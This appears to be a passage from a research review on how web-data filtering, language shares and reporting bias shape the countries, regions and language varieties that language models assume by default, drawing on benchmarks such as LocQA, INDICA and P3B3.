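Raw crawls contain a lot of menus, adverts and spam, so developers filter them. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the filters used for FineWeb. The first ones remove adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a classifier scores below 0.65 for being in English, and pages with poor or repetitive text. After removing near-duplicates, the developers apply further rules about form. For example, they drop a document if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. A forum thread in which neighbours compare what they take to a dinner, one short line at a time, could easily break both of these last rules, even though none of the filters concerns customs.

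Some filters also judge content. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages that a classifier, trained on ratings by one of Meta's Llama 3 models, rates as educational. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, while EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* gives 15 trillion for FineWeb, so the filter removed more than 90% of the text.

*SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on DCLM, a collection with more conversational text. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on school-style exams, and the DCLM models did better on two tests of common sense about everyday situations. This suggests that filtering for educational text discards some everyday knowledge, although the tests did not cover customs that differ between countries.

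Quality is also hard to define, especially across languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) attributes a discrepancy in one classifier's results to its English-only training. In early tests, a language model asked to rate overall quality gave inconsistent ratings. The developers then trained Portuguese classifiers for narrower properties, such as educational content.

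In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and White Mainstream English, the variety normally used on Wikipedia. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Its share of documents in the collections they studied ranged from 0.18% in one with little filtering to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

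C4's list of blocked words had a similar effect. Deas and colleagues found that it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. The labels are rough, since native speakers of African American Language found its features in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

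The study measured dialect, so it is only indirect evidence about customs. But filtering out a community's writing also removes any description of its customs in that writing.

### How much of each language a model sees

Developers decide how much text in each language to use, so the final mix may not match Common Crawl. Nayeem and Rafiei cite English shares of about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, more than twice that of Common Crawl. Both models are old, and the training data for many later ones is not public, so Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text of GPT-4o or Llama 3.

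FineWeb-2, a more recent open collection, covers 1,915 languages, but *DCAD-2000* (2025) classes 1,794 of them as having very few resources. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists the largest shares of FineWeb-2's documents, including Russian (13.3%), Mandarin (12.7%), German (9.4%), Spanish (8.9%), French (7.3%), Portuguese (4.2%) and Standard Arabic (1.3%). The counts behind these shares imply that FineWeb-2 has about 4.6 billion documents, so English would make up roughly 85% of FineWeb-2 and the English-language FineWeb combined.

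The Apertus developers trained on only part of this text. For 20 of the larger languages, including German, Spanish and Arabic, they kept only the 10% or 33% of documents with the highest quality scores. For all other languages, they sampled documents at random. An informal forum post in German therefore had to pass an extra quality test, while a similar post in Korean did not.

English is also more dominant in ready-made datasets than on the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. English accounts for 18% of the world's speakers and 42% of the web pages in Common Crawl, but English-only datasets make up 57% of the site's text data by volume. Datasets that combine English with other languages make up another 30%.

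Cutting the amount of English text as a remedy can remove the customs of smaller English-speaking places. An earlier version of the analysis by Al Ghussin and colleagues used only about one-fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to have too little text on each of the 14 cultural topics. Restoring all the English text closed the gap, even though the amount of text in the region's other main languages had not changed.

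### Customs that locals rarely explain

These figures cover text of every kind, and most of it does not describe customs. People have little reason to write down what everyone around them already does. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme discussed the general problem, known as *reporting bias*, that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that rare and newsworthy events are overrepresented in text. It also draws a parallel with blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals reflect what sighted people say. Those remarks contain too little information to get the colours right. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position with customs, because it cannot observe them.

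Reporting bias probably affects writing about customs. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) defines cultural common sense as knowledge that a group agrees on but may not be obvious to outsiders. A sentence such as "guests here bring fruit" is more useful to a visitor than to a local, so its author is more likely to be a traveller, a migrant, a guidebook writer or a language teacher. Swedengate also began with a guest's account.

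If outsiders write much of this text, they will often write in their own language and usually name the country, because they are contrasting it with home. A model could then learn "guests in C bring fruit" as a fact about a foreign country, without learning to assume it when someone in C asks what to bring. It could also learn the outsiders' mistakes and exaggerations.

Researchers have documented reporting bias in general and shown that language models overcome part of it. It plausibly affects knowledge of customs, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A good test would collect descriptions of customs from training text, separate authors who follow those customs from authors who don't, and compare each group's descriptions with a survey of what people do.

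The closest evidence is again about dialect. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of African American Language to judge texts from C4 that contained its features. They thought 51% of the texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media or from forum users who exaggerated it. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk at home.

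There is also evidence that many customs get written down. CANDLE, a project that searched web text for statements about culture, found more than a million about 386 cultural groups, according to *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). One example in *GD-COMET* (2023) explains that a "Dutch baby" is a German pancake that cooks in the oven. That sentence is mainly useful to people who don't know the dish, so the number of such statements does not show how many come from insiders.

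Reporting bias probably affects some conventions much more than others. Emergency services publish their number because residents need to know it. A French recipe gives the oven temperature in Celsius without explaining that French cooks use Celsius, and a model can learn the convention from thousands of such recipes. No authority publishes the rules for dinner gifts and greetings, and fewer routine texts show people following them.

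The amount of text cannot fully explain a model's defaults. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models favored Japan, which text share does not easily explain, since German has slightly more pages than Japanese. They also found that models' answers concentrated on fewer countries after instruction tuning, which does not change the original training text.

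## Which country a model assumes

We have to look at a model's answers to see which country it assumes, because a country's share of the training text only suggests how much weight the model will give it. The most detailed evidence comes from LocQA, a set of 44 underspecified questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues put to 32 models. The questions include "What is the national currency?", "What are the days of the weekend?" and "What is the most common greeting used over the phone?"

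Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the right answers for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively. Spanish has 20 such locales, English and French have seven each, German has three, and the other eight languages have one or two each. With 44 questions and 49 locales, the set contains 2,156 answers. The annotators had to avoid revealing the country in their translations. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have identified the country as Israel.

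More than half of LocQA's questions are about the state, such as the number of seats in parliament and the date of the constitution. Only a few are about customs that no authority sets, such as what people say when they answer the phone. LocQA is therefore better evidence of which country a model assumes than of how it handles unwritten customs.

Each model received only the question, with no instructions or examples. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the replies and noted which countries' answers each reply presented as correct. The researchers checked 80 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Using GPT-5-mini as the judge instead produced almost the same scores.

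### Counting American answers

To measure how far American answers spread into other languages, the researchers took the share of replies that contained the US answer and subtracted the share that would contain it by coincidence:

US score = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The expected share is the fraction of the language's locales whose correct answer matches the American one. Suppose 8 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales share the US answer to a question. A model that answered for a randomly chosen locale would give that answer 40% of the time. If a model gives it 60% of the time, its US score is 0.2.

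Without the subtraction, answers that countries happen to share, such as Indonesia's drinking age, would count as American. Such matches are common enough to change which type of question looks more American. Among instruction-tuned models, the US answer appeared in 59% of replies to legal questions and 41% of replies to questions about the state. The expected shares were 54% and 10%, so the US score is 0.05 for legal questions and 0.30 for questions about the state.

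Across all models and the 11 non-English languages, the observed share averaged 50% and the expected share 26%, which gives a US score of 0.24. Almost every model had a positive score. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, built by Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. Instruction-tuned models scored higher than the base models they came from.

The US score counts every reply that contains the US answer, whether alone or in a list, so a score of 0.24 does not mean that 24% of replies were wrong. The expected share is based on one country per reply. A model that correctly listed the answer for every Spanish-speaking locale would have a high US score without favouring any country, because the United States is one of the 20 locales.

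A model that seldom gives a definite answer will also have a low score. Across models, the US score correlated at 0.80 with how often replies contained any answer the judge could match. The models ranked similarly when the researchers left out replies with no match, so differences in vagueness don't explain most of the ranking.

The researchers calculated this score only for the United States, so it can't show whether other outside countries appear nearly as often. The Korean reply about phone codes also listed Japan's. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues told models to choose a place themselves, the models mostly chose countries where the prompt's language is official, followed by Japan and the United States.

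### Five kinds of American answer

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into five categories. The table's figure for valid overlap is the 50% minus the figures for the other four categories.

| Category | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French question about when the constitution was signed gets the date of the US Constitution |
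| Intrusion: the US answer appears beside a correct local one | 17.5% | A Korean question about "my international phone code" gets the US code as well as Korea's |
| Selection: where locales differ, the reply gives the answer that matches the US | 8.7% | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets "911" |
| Framing: the reply explains the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% | A Spanish question about how many forms verbs have gets an account of Spanish, with English for comparison |
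| Valid overlap: the right local answer happens to match the US one | about 16% | An Indonesian question about the drinking age gets "21" |

The right answer is still in the reply after an intrusion but missing after an erasure, while a selection is right for some users and wrong for others. Erasure and selection together make up about 15% of replies, which is a better guide than the 50% to how often an American answer replaces the others.

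Whether intrusion is a fault is debatable. The Korean question named no country, and some Korean speakers live in the United States, so a list that includes the US code could help them. The stronger complaint is that models consistently add the United States, whatever language the question is in.

*Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about inventions and discoveries with disputed credit, and found a similar pattern in almost 76,000 answers. Alexander Popov, whom Russia credits with inventing the radio, appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian but about half of those in other languages. Alexander Graham Bell, the Wright brothers and Isaac Newton appeared in nearly all answers in every language.

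Asking in Russian therefore added the Russian claimant without removing the internationally famous one. A complete answer about a disputed invention includes a famous rival, so naming both claimants is not an error, as giving a foreign emergency number would be. These answers do suggest that the language of a question can make a local answer more likely without displacing the dominant one.

### Unequal shares within a language

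A question in Spanish could come from any of 20 locales, so Mor-Lan and colleagues also measured which of them the models favoured:

Regional score of a country = its observed share of matches ÷ its expected share of matches

A match is a reply that contains a country's right answer. In an invented test of ten questions, countries A, B and C always have different answers. A model's replies contain A's answer nine times, B's four times and C's twice, because some replies list more than one. A has 9 of the 15 matches, or 60%. Dividing that by its expected share of a third gives a regional score of 1.8. B's score is 0.8 and C's is 0.4. A score above 1 means the model gives a country's answer more often than expected, and a score below 1 means less often.

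| Language | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, DR Congo, Mali |

The United States appears in the Spanish row because it has a large Spanish-speaking population. An answer that assumes American conventions is therefore right for some users who ask in Spanish, although the model may have given it for unrelated reasons.

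Answers that list more than one convention also affect this score. Suppose five countries share a language, and four of them have the same answer while the fifth has a different one. A model that answers for one randomly chosen country will usually give the shared answer, so each of the four has an expected share of 24% and the fifth has only 6%. A model that lists both answers matches all five countries, giving each a share of 20%. The fifth country then gets a regional score of 3.4, even though the model did not prefer it. This effect may explain part of a high score for a country whose answers differ from those of other countries with the same language, as Spain's emergency number differs from Mexico's.

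The widest gaps between countries were in leisure and culture, where scores deviated from 1 by an average of 0.69. The US scored only 0.07. But this category has only three questions: whether the national team has won football's World Cup, the average number of children in a family, and the retirement age. So it is weak evidence about customs such as greetings or dinner gifts.

### How much population explains

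Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each country's average regional score with the number of people there who speak the language. A logarithmic curve accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for a straight line.

On the logarithmic curve, a country with ten times as many speakers as another has a regional score only 0.19 higher, and one with a hundred times as many has a score 0.38 higher. The number of speakers therefore makes a modest difference, and each additional million adds less than the one before.

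This fits the researchers' phrase "demographic probability engines" only in the loose sense that more populous countries get more answers. The phrase could also suggest that a model gives answers in proportion to population, as in the representative method for the dinner question. A country with ten times as many speakers would then get about ten times as many answers, which is far from what the curve shows.

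The curve also leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. The DR Congo, for example, has one of the world's largest French-speaking populations but is under-represented. Some of the scatter is unavoidable, because a regional score compares a country with others that share its language, while the curve uses the country's absolute number of speakers. Whether a country with ten million speakers counts as large depends on the language.

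The amount of text each country produces might explain more than its population does, but the researchers compared only curves based on population. France's lead over the DR Congo and Mali would fit its much larger share of web pages better than its population. Testing this properly would require comparing scores with the amount of text from each locale, which is hard to measure.

### American errors when the question names the country

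The researchers then specified the country by placing a label such as "Locale: Mexico" before the question, so an unspecified country could no longer explain an American answer.

Among all 32 models, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (correlation 0.49). The correlation was 0.64 among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default persists as models improve, rather than being a fallback for missing knowledge.

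American answers can make up a larger share of a model's mistakes even as they become less frequent overall. Suppose a weaker model answers 60% of questions correctly and 10% of its mistakes are American, while a stronger model answers 90% correctly and 20% of its mistakes are American. Wrong American answers then make up 4% of the weaker model's replies and 2% of the stronger model's.

The judge also counted a wrong reply as American if it mentioned the US answer only for comparison, so some of these errors may not be substitutions. The result is good evidence that American answers are among the last mistakes to disappear as models improve, but it does not show that better models give more of them.

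### Law and public services in English and Chinese

Replies that compare countries or stay general make it harder to see which country a model assumes by default. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, therefore tested the effect of an instruction that discourages such replies. They wrote 60 short phrases about law and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and prepared matching versions in English and Chinese.

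These prompts went to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered under three conditions that differed in the system prompt, an instruction that a service's operator places before the user's message. The first condition had no system prompt. The second had an instruction to answer directly and concisely as a helpful assistant, and the third had an instruction to give only the single best answer.

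This produced 2,520 replies. A bilingual annotator labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. A second person relabelled 150 replies and chose the same label for 83% of them.

The table combines the seven models and leaves out the helpful-assistant condition, which made much less difference than the demand for one answer.

| Prompt language and instruction | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | General principles |
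|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

In English, nearly three-quarters of the replies compared countries or stayed general without the instruction, but three-quarters used American rules when it was included. The instruction contains no information about the user's location, so including it means that a user in Canada or India who asks the same question would probably get an answer about the United States instead of a hedged one.

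In Chinese, the models already used China's rules in half of their replies, and the instruction hardly changed that share overall. Comparisons almost disappeared, but general replies became more common. The share using China's rules rose from 43% to 59% for the American models and fell from 62% to 46% for the Chinese ones.

The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. The Chinese models used American rules 81% of the time when they had to give one answer in English, compared with 70% for the American models. In Chinese, the American models almost never used American rules. Under every condition, all seven models used China's rules more often in Chinese than in English, and American rules more often in English.

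Some of this effect may come from the prompts' wording, which can suggest a country without naming it. The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt uses the Chinese term for administrative reconsideration, which is the name of a procedure in mainland law. Wang and Suresh also caution that companies may add hidden instructions to the models they offer online, so the audit shows what answers users of these services get but doesn't explain why they get them.

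American rules were nearly absent from the Chinese replies, which seems to conflict with LocQA, where American answers turned up in many languages. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies count answers. If a Chinese reply explains the rules in China and then those in the United States, LocQA counts an American answer, while Wang and Suresh label the reply "several countries". The topics also differ, and legal questions had the lowest US score of any topic in LocQA. Neither study supports the claim that models simply apply American rules in every language.

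### Which country the answers resemble

Many questions about everyday norms have no single right answer to grade against, so researchers can instead measure how closely a model's answers resemble those for each country.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate how appropriate people in each of 90 societies would find 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, with ten situations. The models then rated the same scenarios with no society named.

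In three of the models, the ratings given when no society was named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close the models' estimates for each were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so the models were not favoring it because they treated it as a typical society.

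The match was weaker against a survey of more than 25,000 real people. In that survey's data, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest to the ratings the models gave when no society was named. The models' default was therefore closer to their own portrayal of Americans than to the survey responses of actual Americans. That portrayal may be wrong, but the survey is also imperfect, since most respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative.

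The models also made societies look too similar, with differences between them less than half as large as in the survey. When all the countries lie close together, a small change in the ratings can change which one is nearest.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, likewise found that most of the eight models they tested leaned towards the United States when the prompt specified no culture. They used a questionnaire about cultural values, so their result is less direct evidence about everyday conventions.

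### Metaphors with no country named

*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) found a less consistent pattern. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or specified no culture. The model completed each combination 20 times, producing 600 metaphors, all in English.

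A second model converted each metaphor into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for each set of 20 metaphors, then tested whether the average for the unspecified set was closer to the American average or to another country's.

| Concept | Unspecified set closer to the US than to | Unspecified set closer than to the US to |
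|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

Of the 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another country, and 12 showed no clear difference. The two results for Japan and Brazil are the weakest kind the researchers counted as significant, and with 20 comparisons, one or two such results could arise by chance. The strongest results, for time and death, favoured the United States.

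Even those results may instead reflect how repetitive some countries' metaphors were. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it. Most of those for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A set that repeats one distinctive image is likely to be far from any general set, whether or not the general set is American. Japan's metaphors for death were the most varied in Chang and colleagues' figures, and Japan was the only country for which the unspecified set was not clearly closer to the United States. The study therefore gives some support to an American default for particular concepts in one model, but not to a general one.

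Models favour different countries in other open-ended tasks. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), researchers asked people and six models to pick a successful country and write about it. Asian countries made up 47% of people's choices and 57% to 100% of the models' choices, depending on the model. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people suggested English, but no model did.

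However, choosing a country as a good example is different from assuming that a user lives there. A model could often choose an Asian country as an example of success and still give American tax rules to anyone who asks in English. The models' frequent choice of Japan when told to pick a place may also reflect Japan's popularity as an example more than any assumption about the user.

### What the different methods measure

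Open questions, like those in LocQA, produce replies closest to what users see, because the model can list answers for several countries or answer in general terms. These replies are hard to score. A list of answers for five countries counts as a match for all five, although the user may read only the first. A vague reply counts for no country, even if the model would give the American answer when asked to be specific.

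Telling a model to give one answer shows which country it assumes most often, but can exaggerate that country's lead, as always choosing the most likely answer did in the dinner example. Forcing a choice can also create a preference the model does not otherwise express, as Khan and colleagues found when they removed the neutral option from questions comparing human lives in different countries.

Wang and Suresh's results allow a partial check because they include the same prompts with and without the instruction. Across the seven models, the instruction made English replies more likely to use a single country's rules, but the share of those replies that used American rules barely changed, from 83% without the instruction to 82% with it. However, that share fell from 96% to 76% for the American models and rose from 63% to 90% for the Chinese ones, so a forced answer is not a reliable guide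 to which country's rules an individual model would use without the instruction.

Similarity scores can cover norms, values and metaphors, where there is no single right answer to count. But one country will always be the closest, even if none is close. The result also depends on the comparison, since the United States ranks differently in the models' estimates and in the survey. A similarity score also doesn't measure whether a particular user got the wrong advice.

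These methods can give different results for the same model. If a reply in Korean lists Korea's phone code first and the US code second, LocQA records an American answer. If the same model must give only one code, it may give Korea's, and then there is no American answer to record. Both replies would include the right code for a user in Seoul, but only the list would include the right one for a Korean speaker in Los Angeles.

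## Regions and communities within a language or country

Korea's international phone code is the same throughout the country, but the usual gift for a couple who have just had a baby varies across India. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five parts of India what to give. Those in the north said jewellery, those in the south bangles, those in the east and west clothes, and those in the centre jewellery and sweets.

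The question comes from INDICA, a test of everyday customs within India. It covers eight areas of life: personal relations, education, clothing, food, communication, finance, festivals and rituals, and traffic and transport. The researchers recruited five people online from each region, all of whom had spent most of their lives there, and each answered 611 open-ended questions. They counted a region's answer as settled only when at least four of its five participants gave the same one. They dropped the 96 questions on which no region reached that threshold, which left 515.

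| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| "During which times of year are discounts most commonly offered?" | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| "What fabrics are seen as auspicious for celebration wear?" | Silk | Silk and cotton | No agreement | Silk | Silk |
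| Are tinted car windows allowed? | No | No | No | No | No |

All five regions had a settled answer to 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those (39.4%). The researchers conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional. The figure is low partly because matching was strict, with "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, and partly because all five regions had to match. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions for which both had a settled answer. North and Central agreed most often, and South and East least often.

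Agreement among the regions varied widely by topic. All five regions agreed on 12 of the 53 questions about traffic and transport, but on only 2 of the 109 about festivals and rituals.

Dividing India into five regions still leaves many questions without a single answer per region, because people within a region often disagreed too. In 37% of the question-region pairs for the 515 questions, fewer than four participants agreed on an answer. The figure is 47% if the 96 discarded questions are included.

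With only five people per region, chance also affects the results. If 70% of a region follows a custom, four or more of its five participants will name it only about 53% of the time. If two regions are both evenly split between the same two customs, four or more participants will agree in both regions about 14% of the time, and in half of those cases the regions will seem to have different customs. The participants probably also included too many English speakers who spend a lot of time online. INDICA is good evidence that customs vary widely within India, but weaker evidence of any one region's customs.

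### When the question names the region

Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, with the region named: "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The models had to answer in one sentence, and another model compared each reply with the participants' answer. Depending on the model, 13.4% to 20.9% of replies were fully correct, 10.6% to 17.8% were wrong, and the rest were partly correct.

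Most of the partly correct replies included details that the participants had not mentioned. The judge marked a reply down for any significant addition, even a true one. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude, 89 had only this fault. Some additions are harmless. Participants in Central India said that men commonly wear rings every day, and Qwen's reply also listed a chain and a wristwatch. Other additions could mislead. For example, Llama listed making eye contact as something pupils in western India should not do while a teacher is speaking.

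The low scores therefore suggest imprecision more than ignorance. They also don't show how much naming the region affected the models' answers, because a general answer about India could earn half marks in all five regions and the study never asked the same questions with only "in India". The share of fully correct replies differed by only three to five points between regions, as one would expect if many replies were general.

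### The region behind "Indian"

A second experiment tested which regions' practices the models assume by default within India. It used 79 multiple-choice questions on which the regions had at least three different answers. The prompt described the question as being about Indian cultural practices but named no region, and each option was the answer of one or more regions. The table compares the models' choices with random choice.

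| Region | Average of eight models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 37% more often than chance | 25% to 46% more |
| North | 21% more often | 14% to 32% more |
| South | 12% less often | 5% to 21% less |
| East | 18% less often | 0% to 30% less |
| West | 27% less often | 14% to 37% less |

All eight models favoured Central and North India, so a user in Kolkata or Mumbai who specifies "in India" may still get another region's custom. Greater knowledge of the centre and north does not seem to explain this preference, since the models were about equally accurate on every region when the question named it.

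The statistics overstate how certain this result is. The researchers asked each question 30 times and treated all 2,370 replies from a model as separate evidence, but a model that repeats its answer adds little after the first reply. Counting each question once would reduce the strongest test result, Qwen's, from 209 to about 7, below the usual significance threshold of 9.5. The lean is clear on these 79 questions, but it might be weaker on others. The comparison with chance also gives each region equal weight, although their populations differ.

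Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the default comes from the large amount of web text in Hindi, which people speak mainly in the north and centre. Kannada, Odia and Assamese have 10 to 100 times less web text. The researchers also mention that models break words from rarer languages into less meaningful fragments, and that Hindi films dominate the image of India at home and abroad. They did not test any of these explanations. The film explanation fits the results only partly, since the Hindi film industry is based in Mumbai, in the region that the models chose least.

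### States and villages

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) divides India more finely, into its 36 states and territories. Its 21,853 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as festivals, food, costume and history, and draw on Wikipedia, a newspaper and websites about travel and customs. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 87% correctly. Models did poorly on Bihar, Jharkhand and the north-eastern states of Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura. They did better on Delhi and Maharashtra, and in general on states with internationally famous cities. GPT-4o matched customs to the right country 93% of the time, but to the right state only 80%.

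These results do not fully match INDICA's. Maharashtra is in the west, which models rarely chose as typical of India, so a model can answer questions about a place well without treating it as the default. Hindi is an official language of both Bihar and Jharkhand, so a large amount of text in a language does not guarantee good answers about every state that uses it. But SANSKRITI mostly covers documented facts, which makes it a better test of famous dances and monuments than of how to treat a guest.

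*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. As in India, performance varied from region to region.

Some customs belong to groups much smaller than a state. In *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) wrote 12 case studies in which a local custom differs from what outsiders would expect, and gave them to five models. In one, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wants to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village. In much of northern India custom forbids this, because villagers of the same caste often belong to the same descent group. All five models approved of the marriage. Another case depended on the relative status of two particular villages. Only Gemini answered it correctly, but its explanation was inaccurate.

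The models did well on better-known exceptions. All five knew that Brahmins in West Bengal may eat meat, and that a married woman of Kerala's Nayyar community may keep living in her mother's house. The models chose the right answer in 33% to 83% of the 12 cases, but none explained more than 42% of the cases correctly. When the researchers added a hint about the custom or region, Llama went from 7 right answers to 11. Some hints, such as one to consider the rules against marrying within a village, nearly gave the answer away.

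Chhikara and colleagues also had native speakers translate each case into a local language, such as Tamil, Marathi or Assamese. Three of the five models chose fewer right answers than in English, and none chose more. Gemini fell from 10 to 6. With the hints included, all five did worse. A local language is a strong cue to local custom, but the likely reason for the decline is that models have seen much less text in these languages and understand them less well. In Eriksson and colleagues' comparison of 90 societies, however, prompts in local languages made estimates of everyday norms modestly more accurate than prompts in English.

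The study has 12 cases, so changing one answer moves a score by about eight points. The models it tested date from 2024. For several customs, it bases its correct answers on ethnographies from the 1930s to the 1960s, so a reply marked as wrong may sometimes describe present practice better.

### Varieties of one language

Vocabulary and grammar are also conventions, and they are easier to score than customs such as dinner gifts. In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo* ("It's the same but not the same"), Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on seven varieties of Spanish. They told each model to answer as a native speaker from a particular area and gave it 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. One question was which verb means "to stand up", which is *levantarse* in Spain and *pararse* in Mexico.

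| Variety | Average right answers out of 30 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Peninsular (Spain) | 22.7 | 29 |
| Chilean | 16.6 | 24 |
| Rioplatense (around the River Plate) | 15.9 | 28 |
| Continental Caribbean | 15.4 | 22 |
| Mexican and Central American | 14.8 | 21 |
| Andean | 13.7 | 21 |
| Antillean | 13.6 | 21 |

Every model did best on Peninsular Spanish. Mexican and Central American Spanish ranked fifth, although Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country. In LocQA, however, answers for Mexico were over-represented, so a model can favour a country's institutions without being good at its dialect.

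Each variety's average score correlated at 0.94 with the number of words from its countries in a large collection of Spanish web text. That fits the idea that the amount of text matters more than population, but the correlation is based on seven points, and Spain is far above the others. The test is also short, and most of the models were small.

Portuguese has the opposite imbalance, because Brazil produces much more text than Portugal. For *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) wrote 74 conversations about everyday matters such as transport and shopping, avoiding signs of either variety, such as the Brazilian *ônibus* or the European *autocarro* for "bus". They scored the models' replies from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

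| Model | No variety named | European Portuguese requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B, trained for European Portuguese | 91.2 | 95.9 |

Most models wrote Brazilian Portuguese by default, but the newest large ones were more balanced and switched almost completely on request. Models that followed the request only weakly at first tended to drift back towards Brazilian as the conversation went on. Balance is not obviously better for users, because a score near 50 can mean that a model mixes Brazilian and European Portuguese in one reply or alternates between them. Neither would suit a reader in Lisbon or São Paulo. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, though its scores agreed well with those of two linguists. The scale does not cover the Portuguese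 of Angola or Mozambique.

Nayeem and Rafiei found that models mostly used American forms when the prompt named no variety of English. Asking for British English shifted the models towards British forms but did not always remove the American default.

Models do not always score highest on expressions from the most populous place where a language is spoken. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about regional Chinese idioms, slang and polite expressions. The models averaged 60.9% on expressions from Taiwan, 58.1% on those from mainland China, 54.2% for Malaysia, 39.4% for Hong Kong and 31.5% for Singapore. The questions differed between regions, so some sets may have been harder. But people scored 79.5% on the Singapore questions and 83.4% on the Taiwanese ones, so difficulty for people explains little of the models' gap between the two.

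Individual models differ widely from these averages. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% on Hong Kong, nearly as high as people did, but only 42.7% on Singapore. GPT-5.1 did worse than DeepSeek on Hong Kong and better on Singapore. Telling five of the models to answer as experts raised their average scores by 1.1 points (for mainland China) to 3.9 points (for Hong Kong). Their original answers had therefore left some of their knowledge unused, but gains this small close little of the gap.

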